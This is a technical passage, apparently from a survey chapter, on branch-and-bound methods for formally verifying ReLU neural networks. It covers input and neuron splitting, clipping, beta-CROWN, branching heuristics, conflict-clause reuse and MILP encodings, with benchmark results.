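The simplest rule is to split the input with the widest range, as the 2021 verifier ZoPE does. ReluVal also uses an estimate of how strongly each input affects the output. During the forward pass, it records a slope for every ReLU, which is 1 for an active neuron, 0 for an inactive one and the range from 0 to 1 for an unstable one. It works backwards through the weights with these slopes to find a range for the derivative of the output with respect to each input. An input's score is the largest absolute value in that derivative range times the width of the input's range.

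In the two-neuron network, the derivative with respect to x₁ is the sum of the two ReLU slopes, so it lies between 0 and 2. The derivative with respect to x₂ is their difference, which lies between −1 and 1. Both inputs have width 2, so x₁ scores 4 and x₂ scores 2, and ReluVal splits x₁.

The same derivatives sometimes make a cut unnecessary. If the range of a derivative excludes zero, the output only rises or only falls as that input increases, so ReluVal checks just the two ends of the input's range. In ablations by Wang and colleagues, this check reduced running time by 17% on average. Choosing which input to cut by its influence, rather than in a fixed order, reduced the average depth of bisection by 11% and running time by up to 96%.

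Kern and colleagues object that neither the width nor the derivative measures the error that a cut should reduce, which comes from unstable neurons inside the network. Their rule estimates how much halving an input's range would tighten the bounds of those neurons. If input i has width wᵢ and appears in the lower and upper formulas of neuron j with coefficients lᵢⱼ and uᵢⱼ, its score is

s(xᵢ) = Σⱼ ½ wᵢ (|lᵢⱼ| + |uᵢⱼ|),

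where the sum covers all unstable neurons. The idea comes from DeepSplit, a 2021 method by VeriNet's developers for choosing which neuron to split. On the 180 ACAS Xu instances, DPNeurifyFV settled 178 in 53 seconds with this rule and 177 in 346 seconds without it. The rule has a weakness of its own, because it ignores how the neurons combine in the output. On the two-neuron network it gives x₁ and x₂ equal scores, although x₁ is the better first cut.

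Some rules estimate the best cut from the relaxation itself. A 2019 method by Vicenç Rúbies-Royo and colleagues solves a linear program for the relaxed network. It then uses the program's shadow prices, which measure how much the optimum would change if a constraint moved slightly, to estimate which cut would improve the bound most. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research agency CEA, has a rule called ReCIPH that compares the inputs' coefficients in the formulas PyRAT has already propagated.

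A verifier can also look for a counterexample in each box. ReluVal runs the network on the box's midpoint. DPNeurifyFV runs it on the input where its upper formula is largest, which it has already found while computing the bound. When Kern and colleagues switched DPNeurifyFV back to midpoints, the total time rose from 53 to 66 seconds.

### How cost grows with the number of inputs

Wang and colleagues proved that enough cuts make the error of interval bounds as small as desired. If the verifier cuts every input range into N equal parts, the output range is too wide by at most

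2Lw/N,

where w is the width of the input region and L is a constant that depends on the network. Doubling N halves this limit. The formula in the paper combines only N boxes, but covering a region with d inputs takes Nᵈ. Halving the error therefore multiplies the number of boxes by 2ᵈ. That factor is 32 for the five inputs of ACAS Xu and about 10²³⁶ for the 784 pixels of a digit image.

Each cut also helps less when there are many inputs, because every input adds to the width of a first-layer neuron's range. If all inputs contribute equally, halving the interval of one of five inputs narrows that range by 10%, while halving the interval of one of 784 narrows it by 0.06%. This fits the earlier finding that neuron splits worked better than bisection on digit classifiers.

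The factor of 2ᵈ assumes a uniform grid, but verifiers split unevenly. They stop splitting a box once its bound is tight enough, and a good rule for choosing which input to split rarely picks one that hardly affects the property. The amount of computation therefore depends more on how many inputs both vary and affect the property than on how many inputs the network has.

Splitting the input region can be practical even for a controller that works from camera images. In 2021, Sydney Katz and colleagues verified a network that steers a taxiing aircraft. They trained an image generator to draw the runway from the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that account for other variation, and connected its output to the controller. The combined network has only four inputs, few enough to split. However, the proof covers only images that the generator can produce, and a real camera may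 produce others.

Problems with few inputs can also be hard. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) tested α,β-CROWN on a controller for a simulated drone that moves in a vertical plane. The drone's state has only six variables, but the standard version of the verifier ran for three days without finishing. The fastest new version took 22 hours and examined 1.1 billion boxes. The property covered a large range of physical states, whereas image benchmarks usually allow only tiny changes to one picture.

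When a controller acts repeatedly, a verifier can split the range of starting states, but relaxation errors still build up over later time steps. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) introduced CLIPPER, which joins all the steps into one computation and can also split the range of a later state. Compared with splitting only the starting states, splitting later states as well made the final set of possible states 1.4 times smaller on a four-variable vehicle model and 1.7 times smaller on a six-variable attitude-control problem, using 96 pieces in both cases. It also took 25% and 15% longer, respectively. The experiment fixed the number of pieces and not the time, so it doesn't show how much of the gap extra starting-state splits could have closed.

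### Input splitting in other tools

Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, uses splitting to run an exact solver in parallel. Haoze Wu and colleagues described this split-and-conquer mode in *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* (2020). Marabou divides the problem by inputs or by neuron states and gives each piece to a worker with a time limit. If a worker runs out of time, Marabou splits its piece again and gives the parts a longer limit. Each worker runs a complete solver, so this mode avoids the problem that input splitting alone has with properties like y ≤ 2.

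The time limits also focus effort on the hard pieces. Wang and colleagues did something similar in ReluVal. Some parts of its search went much deeper than others, leaving most processor cores idle while a few kept working, so they added a routine that moves work from the deep parts to idle threads.

PyRAT combines input splitting with abstract interpretation. CORA, a toolbox from the Technical University of Munich that propagates zonotopes, can split inputs and neurons at the same time. CLIPPER chooses between input and neuron splits by scoring each candidate on how sensitive the output bound is to it, which puts both kinds on the same scale.

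Splitting the input region can also show where a property fails. In one test on an ACAS Xu network, ReluVal varied only the distance to the intruder, from 400 to 10,000, and split that range into about 262,000 pieces. It proved 163,915 of them safe and found counterexamples in 98,229, all at distances above 6,402.

α,β-CROWN has an input-splitting mode too, and Clip-and-Verify builds on it.

### Clip-and-Verify

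For every box, linear bound propagation produces a formula in the inputs. Verifiers typically used only the formula's largest or smallest value, and cut the box again if that value failed to prove the property. Yet the formula may already prove the property on part of the box. On the two-neuron network, y ≤ x₁ + 2 proves y < 2.6 wherever x₁ is below 0.6. Only the strip with x₁ between 0.6 and 1 remains. There both neurons range over [−0.4, 2], and the new bound is

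y ≤ (2x₁ + 0.8)/1.2 ≤ 2.33.

Trimming the box once proves the property without any of the cuts that the earlier proof needed.

Zhou and colleagues call this relaxed clipping. Suppose the unproved part of a box satisfies the constraint g·x + h ≤ 0, and input i has a positive coefficient gᵢ. The verifier sets every other input to whichever end of its range makes its term smallest, then solves g·x + h = 0 for xᵢ. The solution is the largest value xᵢ can still take, and it replaces the old upper limit if it is lower. A negative coefficient gives a new lower limit in the same way. Stanley Bak and colleagues used a similar step in 2020 to trim a zonotope with a single inequality. Clip-and-Verify works with any number of constraints and reuses the trimmed box for every neuron.

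Relaxed clipping has to produce a box, which limits how much it can remove. The constraint x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 excludes half of the square [−1, 1]², but the smallest box around the other half is the whole square. This gets worse with more inputs. For d inputs with equal widths and coefficients, the box starts to shrink only when the unproved part is less than 1/d! of the box's volume, which is under 1% for five inputs. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that relaxed clipping can become ineffective when there are many inputs.

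Their second method, complete clipping, applies the constraints directly to the bounds of hidden neurons. Suppose the unproved part of the square satisfies x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1. Relaxed clipping reduces both inputs to [0, 1], where a = x₁ + x₂ could still be 0, although its true minimum is 1. Complete clipping finds that minimum by adding a multiple β ≥ 0 of 1 − x₁ − x₂. This quantity is never positive on the unproved part, so adding it gives a lower bound on a:

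a ≥ x₁ + x₂ + β(1 − x₁ − x₂) = β + (1 − β)(x₁ + x₂).

Over the original square, the right-hand side is at least β − 2|1 − β|. This bound is largest at β = 1, where it equals 1. With a single constraint, the best β is always either 0 or a value that makes some input's coefficient zero. The verifier sorts these values and finds the exact optimum. With several constraints, it adjusts one multiplier at a time, which gives a sound bound but not always the best one.

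An LP solver could do the same job, but much more slowly. On one hard ACAS Xu property, Gurobi took about 2.5 seconds per round and complete clipping took 0.0028 seconds, with times averaged over 30 million small linear programs. Clipping's bounds had an average error of 0.00085. Clipping handles many small problems in parallel on a GPU, while Gurobi has a high fixed overhead for each one. Even when Zhou and colleagues stopped Gurobi after a single iteration, it took 2.1 seconds.

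The table shows the effect on three benchmarks. The first contains controllers whose stability proof requires an energy-like quantity, called a Lyapunov function, to keep falling. The last, nn4sys, contains networks that replace parts of computer systems, such as database indexes. Box counts are in millions and times are in seconds.

| Version | Stability: boxes | Stability: time | ACAS Xu: boxes | ACAS Xu: time | nn4sys: boxes | nn4sys: time |
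|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 142.3 | 115 | 7.15 | 281 | 4.44 | 1,581 |
| Relaxed, before each cut | 92.4 | 99 | 3.12 | 151 | 2.69 | 1,194 |
| Relaxed, after each cut | 66.4 | 98 | 2.56 | 150 | 2.30 | 1,166 |
| Relaxed and complete | 5.3 | 84 | 1.53 | 169 | 2.14 | 2,846 |

Clipping removes more when it follows each cut, because the verifier then trims each half separately using the parent's formula. Complete clipping always leaves the fewest boxes, but the running time does not fall in proportion. On the stability benchmark, complete clipping removed 96% of the boxes but reduced the time by only 27%. On nn4sys, it removed about half of the boxes but took 80% longer than no clipping, while relaxed clipping alone reduced the time by about a quarter.

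On ACAS Xu, almost all the time saved by clipping comes from two instances. One timed out at 120 seconds without clipping and took 7 to 9 seconds with it. The other's time fell from 19 seconds to between 2.6 and 3.6. The remaining instances averaged about one second with or without clipping, and complete clipping made them slightly slower.

The benefit was much larger on the drone controller. Relaxed clipping took 58 hours and 2.6 billion boxes, and adding complete clipping reduced this to the 22 hours and 1.1 billion boxes mentioned above. On a version of the problem with a larger region, only complete clipping finished within three days, and it took 29 hours.

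Both methods also work with neuron splitting, because fixing a neuron's state gives a linear constraint on the inputs. Here they address a different bottleneck: recomputing intermediate bounds is slow, so verifiers usually compute them once and keep them for all later pieces. On one network with about 6,000 hidden neurons, full propagation took about 10 seconds per piece, while evaluating the stored formulas on a trimmed box took 0.3 seconds. With clipping, the verifier proved 126 properties instead of 119 on a benchmark of CIFAR-100 image classifiers, and 140 instead of 135 on TinyImageNet.

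On these larger networks, the verifier has to choose which neurons to refine. Zhou and colleagues rank them by how much their relaxation error is likely to affect the output. On the stability benchmark, refining more neurons steadily reduced the total time, from 13.4 seconds with none refined to 7.7 with all of them. On image classifiers, refining every neuron was slower than refining only the top 20 in each layer. It took 22.7 seconds per instance on TinyImageNet, compared with 15.1 for the top 20, even though it left fewer pieces to examine. On a smaller CIFAR-10 network, refining the top 20 proved 86 properties, compared with 84 without clipping, but saved no time, averaging 4.24 seconds instead of 4.20. The paper's text reports a time saving of up to 19% in this test, but its table does not show it. Refining every neuron in that network removed more than two-thirds of the pieces but nearly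 doubled the average time, to 8.23 seconds.

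## Splitting on neuron states

Neuron splitting divides a problem by the state of an unstable neuron instead of by the value of an input. In each piece, that neuron is linear, so it no longer needs a relaxation.

Suppose the verifier splits the two-neuron network on a. Where a ≤ 0, only ReLU(b) is left, and its upper line gives

y ≤ b/2 + 1 ≤ 2.

Where a ≥ 0, ReLU(a) equals a, but b still needs its line:

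y ≤ a + b/2 + 1 = 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1 ≤ 3.

This is no better than the bound on the whole box. Splitting the second piece on b removes the last relaxation. If b ≥ 0, then y = a + b = 2x₁ ≤ 2, and if b ≤ 0, then y = a ≤ 2. The three pieces therefore give the exact maximum, whereas three boxes gave a bound of 2.5.

Splitting the input region is sometimes better than splitting on neurons. To prove y < 2.7, a single cut at x₁ = 0 is enough, because the upper bounds on y over the two halves are 4/3 and 8/3. Neuron splitting still needs three pieces. An input cut can stabilise many neurons at once, while a neuron split fixes the state of one neuron and does little to tighten the bounds in earlier layers.

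### Early tools as branch and bound

A branch-and-bound verifier needs a rule for splitting, a method for bounding each piece and an order for processing the pieces. Bunel and colleagues described four earlier tools in these terms.

| Verifier | Splits | How it chooses the split | How it bounds a piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReluVal | inputs | estimated influence on the output | symbolic intervals |
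| Neurify | neurons | estimated influence on the output | sloping lines and an LP solver |
| Reluplex | neurons | number of repairs to the neuron | LP with a constant upper limit on each ReLU |
| Planet | neurons | no particular rule | LP with a sloping upper line on each ReLU |

None of the four gave priority to promising pieces. The table also shows that Reluplex's upper bound is as loose as ReluVal's constant, because its linear program lets an unstable ReLU output any value up to u, even when the neuron's input is negative.

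Separating the parts of a verifier let Bunel and colleagues swap them one at a time. They built two tools that split the input. BaB halves the widest input range, while BaBSB estimates the new bound for every possible cut and picks the cut with the best estimate. A third tool, reluBaB, splits on the first unstable neuron in the earliest layer that has one. All three use an LP solver to recompute the intermediate bounds in every piece.

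Reluplex, the best older tool, settled 79.3% of 188 ACAS Xu properties within two hours. BaBSB settled 98.4% within one hour, and reached 79.3% about a hundred times faster than Reluplex. Splitting on neurons instead of inputs made little difference here, since BaB and reluBaB performed about equally well. Choosing the right input to split mattered much more, as BaBSB needed about a tenth as many pieces as BaB.

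Tighter bounds also helped. reluBaB uses the same kind of split and the same relaxation as Planet, but it settled far more properties because it recomputed the intermediate bounds. It did so despite taking 1.69 seconds on each piece, compared with 0.0015 seconds for Planet. Some of the gap between the old and new tools may come from the LP solver, since Reluplex and Planet used the free GLPK and the new tools used Gurobi.

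The results changed on a digit classifier with 784 inputs and 1,226 ReLUs. Bunel and colleagues first tested easy properties, which an exact MILP solver settled within 100 seconds. In the same time, four verifiers that split on neurons (Planet, Reluplex, Neurify and reluBaB) settled none of them, while BaBSB, which splits on inputs, settled a few. So neuron splitting was not enough by itself, even with this many inputs.

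BaBSR did succeed on these properties. It also splits on neurons, but it chooses them by quickly estimating how much each split would help, and it uses intermediate bounds that are fast to compute instead of solving an LP for each one. On a larger digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs, it clearly beat the MILP solver. On the smaller network, it lost narrowly on the hardest properties, possibly because its estimates become less accurate after many splits.

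Input splitting can also do badly on networks with few inputs. Bunel and colleagues constructed networks with 5 to 25 inputs in which the neurons of each layer were highly correlated. The two input splitters did worst on these networks, and the MILP solver did best. BaBSR also struggled, because its estimate treats neurons separately, even though fixing one could nearly determine several others.

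### Putting a split into the bound

Linear bound propagation loses information after a neuron split. It replaces the ReLU with zero or with its input, but then ignores the condition that made the replacement valid. Suppose one branch of the split requires x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 and the verifier needs the largest value of x₁ + x₂. That maximum is 0, but propagation maximises over the whole input box and returns 2.

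This can prevent a proof even after every neuron has been split. Xu and colleagues give the example of a network that has one input x in [−1, 1] and two identical neurons, and outputs ReLU(x) − ReLU(x). The property to prove is that the output is never negative, which is true because the output is always 0. In the piece where the first neuron is inactive and the second active, the output formula is −x, and propagation returns a lower bound of −1. The first state requires x ≤ 0 and the second requires x ≥ 0, so only x = 0 is possible, but propagation does not use these conditions. No neuron is left to split, so the verifier cannot finish the proof.

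Xu and colleagues kept an LP solver as a fallback for such cases. Their verifier called it when 12,000 pieces had accumulated without a proof. Whenever the solver eliminated a piece, the verifier then tested the larger piece it came from, since eliminating the larger piece would remove all of its descendants.

*Beta-CROWN* removes the need for the fallback by adding a multiplier for each split. In the piece where x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, the quantity −β(x₁ + x₂) is never negative if β ≥ 0, so adding it to a formula preserves an upper bound:

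x₁ + x₂ ≤ (1 − β)(x₁ + x₂) ≤ 2|1 − β|.

With β = 0 the bound is 2, as before. It falls to the exact answer, 0, at β = 1 and rises again for larger β. Every nonnegative β gives a sound bound, so the verifier can search for a good value by gradient steps, as it does for the slopes of the lower lines. Complete clipping later applied the same technique to constraints on the inputs.

In a deep network, the backward pass applies the multiplier β when it reaches the layer of a split neuron. For a lower bound, it adds β to the coefficient of that neuron's input if the neuron is inactive and subtracts β if it is active. In the example with two identical neurons, adding β for the inactive one turns −x into (β − 1)x. At β = 1 the formula is 0, which completes the proof.

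The multipliers also reveal contradictions. For example, suppose a piece's conditions require both x ≤ −0.5 and x ≥ 0.5. Then x + 0.5 and 0.5 − x must both be at most 0, so adding β times each of them preserves a lower bound. Their sum is 1, so this raises the lower bound by β. Since β can be arbitrarily large, the lower bound can grow without limit, which means that the piece contains no inputs.

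With fixed intermediate bounds and the best slopes and multipliers, β-CROWN gives exactly the same bound as an LP solver given the same splits. Like α-CROWN, it can tighten the bound further by also improving the intermediate bounds. Giving every hidden neuron its own slopes and multipliers would take too many variables, so neurons in the same layer share them. For L layers of d neurons, the number of variables then grows as L²d instead of L²d². In CLIPPER, Akinwande and colleagues apply the multipliers to neural controllers.

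### Replacing the LP solver

BaBSR spent most of its time solving linear programs. On the easy properties of the smallest CIFAR-10 network that Xu and colleagues tested, it examined an average of 585 branches and spent about 0.9 seconds on each. Their own verifier needed 2,589 branches but spent only about 5 milliseconds on each, so it was much faster overall.

Their ablation had already shown that processing many pieces on a GPU was useless without tuned slopes. A comparison with another GPU verifier, BDD+ BaBSR, gives a further clue to the source of the speedup. BDD+ BaBSR also avoids LP solving and uses the same basic rule for choosing neurons, but it computes bounds by splitting the optimisation problem into layers. It averaged 16 seconds on the easy properties, close to the 12 seconds for linear bound propagation, and the two were about equal on the hard ones, at 628 and 634 seconds.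 Much of the advantage over BaBSR therefore came from replacing the LP solver with either of these GPU-friendly methods. On a deeper network, however, linear bound propagation was almost three times faster than BDD+ BaBSR, averaging 82 seconds against 230.

Adding the multipliers brought another large improvement. The next table gives averages over 100 properties for each of two CIFAR-10 networks, with a one-hour limit. FSB is a more careful rule for choosing which neurons to split.

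| Version | Base: seconds | Base: branches | Base: timeouts | Deep: seconds | Deep: branches | Deep: timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR, with an LP solver | 2,368 | 1,021 | 36% | 2,751 | 401 | 39% |
| Fast and Complete | 695 | 119,523 | 17% | 106 | 2,455 | 1% |
| β-CROWN, BaBSR's rule | 226 | 509,609 | 6% | 6.1 | 205 | 0% |
| β-CROWN, FSB | 118 | 208,018 | 3% | 5.7 | 41 | 0% |

*Beta-CROWN* takes the times for the first two rows from the tools' own developers, so the hardware may differ. The branch counts are more informative. On the deep network, β-CROWN with BaBSR's rule needed about a twelfth as many branches as Fast and Complete, as expected from tighter bounds. On the base network, it examined four times as many branches as Fast and Complete in a third of the time, so the gain there came mainly from faster processing. The table cannot show how much of that was due to better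 code, different hardware or fewer calls to an LP solver.

A fast complete verifier is also useful when it runs out of time, because the weakest bound among its remaining pieces is still a sound bound for the whole problem. *Beta-CROWN* compares this approach with SDP-FO, which uses semidefinite programming, a much tighter and slower relaxation. On one digit classifier, many splits with a loose relaxation worked far better than a single bound from a tight one. β-CROWN proved 70.5% of images robust in an average of 21 seconds per image, while SDP-FO proved 43.4% and took more than 20 hours per image. CROWN without any splitting proved 1%. No sound verifier could exceed 76.5%, because an attack found counterexamples for the other 23.5% of images.

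### Choosing the neuron

A poor split early in the search can make the verifier repeat much of the same work in both pieces. Trying every unstable neuron and comparing the resulting bounds would avoid most bad choices but take too long. BaBSR therefore uses a single backward pass to estimate how much splitting on each unstable neuron would improve the bounds.

Take a neuron whose output has coefficient ν in the quantity that the verifier is bounding from above. Let c be the constant in the neuron's weighted sum, λ = u/(u − l) the slope of its upper line and g = u|l|/(u + |l|) the gap between that line and the ReLU at zero. BaBSR's score is

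s = |min(λνc, (λ − 1)νc) + g · max(ν, 0)|.

The last term is the relaxation error that the split removes. It is zero when ν is negative, because the bound then uses the lower line, which passes through the origin. The other term estimates the effect on the neuron's constant of changing the slope from λ to 0 or 1, and takes the less favourable case. The score leaves out any effect on earlier layers. In the two-neuron network, c = 0, ν = 1 and g = 1 for both neurons, so they tie at 1.

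DeepSplit also estimates how a split would tighten the relaxations of other neurons. FSB (filtered smart branching) uses BaBSR's scores only to shortlist candidates. It then tries splitting each one, computes the new bounds and keeps the best. In β-CROWN, FSB roughly halved the average time on the base network. On the deep network, it reduced the number of branches by 80% but the time by only 7%, partly because the trials take time.

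Some groups have trained neural networks to choose the splits. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, a learned rule left 18% of properties on the deep network unsettled, compared with 54% for BaBSR. Both methods used an LP solver to bound the pieces. *Learning to Split* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to choose splits. But learned rules need training in advance, and they may work less well on networks unlike those in the training data.

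*Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) extends FSB's trial splits to two levels. For each candidate, the method splits a second neuron inside both pieces before scoring the result. It favours splits that make progress on both pieces, since the verifier has to finish both. Looking ahead takes a lot of computation, so the method does it only near the top of the search, where a bad choice does the most damage, and then returns to a faster rule.

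The method was tested in two very different verifiers. In Marabou, adding lookahead to BaBSR's rule raised the number of settled instances from 30 to 47 out of 235 on a benchmark whose properties cover broad input regions, but made little difference on digit classifiers. The overhead was obvious on easy problems, one of which went from 0.2 seconds to 2.5. One hard problem dropped from 538 seconds to 66. In α,β-CROWN, which already used FSB, lookahead settled only two more instances out of 1,072, although average times fell by 4% to 22%.

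Lookahead can also prove facts about other neurons. Suppose a trial split on one neuron shows that a second neuron has a positive input in both pieces. The second neuron is then active throughout the original problem, and the verifier never has to split it. On nn4sys, the benchmark of networks for computer systems, lookahead with BaBSR's rule saved time only when it included this step. All versions settled 80 instances, but the average time was 127 seconds without lookahead, 148 with lookahead alone and 115 with lookahead and this step. Davis and colleagues did not use the step in α,β-CROWN, whose rule for choosing slopes can loosen later bounds when intermediate bounds become tighter.

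Splitting on relations between neurons may work better than splitting on a single neuron's state. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) does this by considering separately the cases where the difference between neurons is positive and where it is negative.

### Choosing which piece to examine next

The order in which the verifier checks the pieces matters little if the property is true, because it has to prove the property on every piece. If the property is false, the search ends at the first counterexample, so a good order can save most of the work.

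*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) presents Oliva, a verifier built around this difference. Oliva ranks pieces by how likely they are to contain a counterexample, based on how far the computed bound falls short of proving the property and how many splits produced the piece. The number of splits matters because each one leaves fewer relaxed neurons, which makes the bound less likely to be a false alarm. In the paper's worked example, two pieces have bounds of −2 and −1.8. Oliva divides the piece with the bound of −2 next and finds a counterexample there, making two fewer visits than a first-come, first-served search.

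A greedy search can get stuck in a region that only looks promising. A second version of Oliva therefore uses ideas from simulated annealing, an optimisation method that accepts some unpromising choices early and fewer of them as it proceeds. This version also makes random choices, so a repeated run may find a counterexample that the first missed.

On 690 problems from five image classifiers, the largest speedups were 25 times for digits and 80 times for CIFAR-10. The gains were greatest where the property was false. Bunel and colleagues had already programmed their verifiers to work on the piece with the lowest bound first, so the idea was not entirely new.

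### Learning from failed combinations

When a set of choices leads to a contradiction, a modern satisfiability solver looks for the subset that caused it and stores a conflict clause, a rule that forbids that subset from then on. Reluplex and Planet inherited this technique from the solvers they were built on.

The two-neuron network shows why the subset matters. To prove y < 2.6, the verifier eliminated the piece where a is active and b is inactive. Knowing that b is inactive is enough to eliminate it, because y ≤ a/2 + 1 ≤ 2 whenever b is inactive. A clause that mentions both neurons would be useless in the rest of this search, which never returns to the same combination. If the clause instead requires only that b be active in any counterexample, it applies whatever the state of a, and in a larger network it could eliminate pieces in many other parts of the search.

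NeuralSAT, which Hai Duong, ThanhVu Nguyen and Matthew Dwyer introduced in 2023, combines this kind of learning with linear bounds. It treats neuron states as true-or-false variables and assigns them one at a time, using bounds on the network to check whether a partial assignment could still contain a counterexample. If not, NeuralSAT learns a clause and can jump back over several decisions at once. Verifiers can also turn failed combinations into cutting planes to use in later bounds.

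Clauses can remain useful after a search ends, because people often run a series of similar queries. To find the largest safe change to an image, for example, a program might try one radius after another. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) store the clauses from each query and reuse them in the next. This is sound when the network is the same and the new query's input region and set of forbidden outputs both lie inside the old ones. Any counterexample to the new query would then also have been a counterexample to the old one, so a combination of neuron states that was impossible before is still impossible. A query at a larger radius cannot reuse clauses from a smaller one, because its input region includes points the earlier query did not cover.

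Their implementation adds a satisfiability solver to Marabou. After the usual bounding step, this solver compares the neuron states fixed so far with the stored clauses. It may find that the clauses forbid this combination or determine the state of another neuron. A stored clause can help even if it lists every split that led to the failed piece, because the new search may split in a different order.

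In a test on 1,000 digit images, Marabou determined the safe radius within the time limit for 185 images when it reused clauses, compared with 160 when it didn't. The average time fell from 316 seconds to 234. Marabou recorded about 107 clauses per image, but stored clauses eliminated a piece or fixed a neuron only about eight times.

The gain was larger when Marabou verified a stability property for a spacecraft docking controller by splitting the input region. Each half lies inside the region it came from, so Marabou can reuse every clause from that region. Reuse cut the average time over 491 queries from 84 seconds to 44. Without it, two queries timed out at the 1,200-second limit, which explains at most about 5 seconds of the difference. The averages exclude another 189 queries that Marabou solved without splitting the region, since those had no clauses to reuse.

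In a third test, Marabou searched for small sets of pixels that were enough to determine how a network classified a traffic sign. Only 70 of 1,000 images produced any clauses that later queries could use. For those 70, reusing clauses reduced the average set from 848.5 pixels to 844.2. Reuse didn't help for about the first 20 seconds, while Marabou was still collecting clauses, but after that Marabou tended to reach smaller sets sooner with reuse than without it.

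## Using fast bounds to speed up exact solvers

A MILP solver also runs branch and bound, and on a neural network it splits on neuron states. However, it is a general-purpose program that doesn't use the fact that its constraints describe a network. Its speed depends heavily on the intermediate bounds in those constraints. Early MILP verifiers computed these bounds with interval arithmetic or used one large constant for every neuron. Later ones used tighter bounds from the fast, incomplete methods.

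### One binary variable per unstable neuron

Let z be the input of an unstable neuron, h its output, and l < 0 < u its intermediate bounds. The usual encoding adds a variable δ, which must be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

h ≥ 0
h ≥ z
h ≤ uδ
h ≤ z − l(1 − δ)

When δ = 0, the first and third constraints force h to be 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0. The fourth reduces to h ≤ z − l, which holds because z ≥ l. When δ = 1, the second and fourth force h to equal z, the first then requires z ≥ 0, and the third reduces to h ≤ u. The constraints therefore describe the ReLU exactly. A stable neuron needs no binary variable, because its output h is always z or always 0, and both are linear.

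The solver begins by letting δ take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into a linear program. The third and fourth constraints then allow the largest h when δ = (z − l)/(u − l), which gives

h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

This is the sloping upper line that Planet and Neurify use, so loose bounds weaken a MILP solver's first relaxation just as they weaken linear bound propagation.

In the two-neuron network, a and b both range over [−2, 2], and with these bounds the relaxation gives y ≤ x₁ + 2 ≤ 3. Bounds of ±10 would also be correct, but they would make each upper line z/2 + 5, and the relaxation would give y ≤ x₁ + 10 ≤ 11. The solver eventually finds the true maximum of 2 with either pair of bounds, but the looser pair requires more searching. With ±2, three pieces are enough to prove y < 2.6. With ±10, the upper bound on y is 6 instead of 2 on the piece where a is inactive, so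 the solver must split that piece too and work through all four cases, unless it first tightens the bounds itself.

Bounds that are too narrow are worse because they make the verifier unsound. Liu and colleagues note this problem in NSVerify, a MILP verifier that uses a single constant m for all its bounds. In the two-neuron network, limits of ±0.5 would exclude every input for which a or b exceeds 0.5. The solver would then find a maximum of 1, and the verifier would wrongly conclude that y < 1.5.

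### Progressive tightening

An LP solver can compute tight bounds by finding the largest and smallest input of each neuron, but this takes two linear programs per neuron. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, noticed that much of this work is unnecessary, because once a bound shows that a neuron is stable, a tighter bound would not change its encoding. Their verifier first uses interval arithmetic and calls the LP solver only for neurons that it can't prove stable this way. It also computes the upper bound first and skips the lower one if the upper bound shows that the neuron is inactive. It never needs the LP solver in the first hidden layer, where interval arithmetic is exact because the inputs vary independently.

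The verifier also gets tighter bounds by computing them only for the small region around the image being checked, instead of for all valid images, and by keeping l and u separate. Several earlier MILP verifiers had used the larger of |l| and u as the magnitude of both bounds. For a neuron with l = −0.1 and u = 2, the upper line is about 0.095 above the ReLU at zero. Replacing l with −2 raises that gap to 1.

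An ablation removed each of these features in turn. The test network was a convolutional digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs, and each pixel could change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Times are average seconds per image.

| Version | Computing bounds | Solving the MILP | Pieces searched | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full verifier | 3.44 | 0.08 | 1.9 | 0% |
| LP solver without interval arithmetic first | 7.66 | 0.11 | 1.9 | 0% |
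| Bounds computed for all valid images | 1.49 | 56.47 | 650 | 0.5% |
| Same limit above and below zero | 4,465 | 133 | 1,279 | 3% |

Progressive tightening roughly halved the total time but left the search unchanged, as expected, since it only skips unnecessary work. The tightness of the bounds had a much larger effect. With tight bounds, solving the MILP took less than a tenth of a second, and most images needed no search. In the last row, almost all of the time went into computing the bounds, probably because loose relaxations in early layers left many more neurons unstable in later ones. The time in the third row excludes 3,593 seconds spent once on computing bounds that the verifier could reuse for every image.

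With all three features, the verifier took about ten hours on eight processor cores to check the whole test set. It found counterexamples for 4.38% of the images and proved the rest robust. Tjeng and colleagues also ran it on a network with more than 100,000 ReLUs, where it reached its 20-minute limit on only 0.31% of images. They reported that it was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex at finding the smallest change that alters a label. However, they took Reluplex's times from the Fast-Lin paper, so different hardware may explain some of the speedup.

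The total number of neurons turned out to be a poor guide to running time, as these digit classifiers show:

| Network | ReLUs | Unstable, on average | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, trained with an LP-based bound | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 |
| Small convolutional, trained on adversarial examples | 4,804 | 546 | 136 |
| Large convolutional, trained with an LP-based bound | 48,064 | 312 | 46 |
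| One hidden layer, trained with a semidefinite bound | 500 | 298 | 312 |

The second network took almost 40 times as long to verify as the first, although they have the same architecture. The number of unstable neurons only partly explains such differences, since the third and fourth networks have similar numbers of them. The verifier also saves time by ruling out labels that can never score highest, and it could rule out about seven per image on the third network but none on the fourth. Three of these networks were trained to minimise a provable bound on the worst-case error, which tends to make verification easier, so the scale of these results does not carry over to ordinary networks.

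Tjeng and colleagues suggested that methods tighter than interval arithmetic but faster than linear programming, such as Fast-Lin, could further reduce the computation needed. Later tools used such methods.

### Venus

*Efficient Verification of ReLU-Based Neural Networks via Dependency Analysis* (Botoeva, Kouvaros et al., 2020) presented Venus, which combines a MILP solver with two techniques from the other families. Venus computes intermediate bounds by symbolic interval propagation, and it splits the input region before calling the solver.

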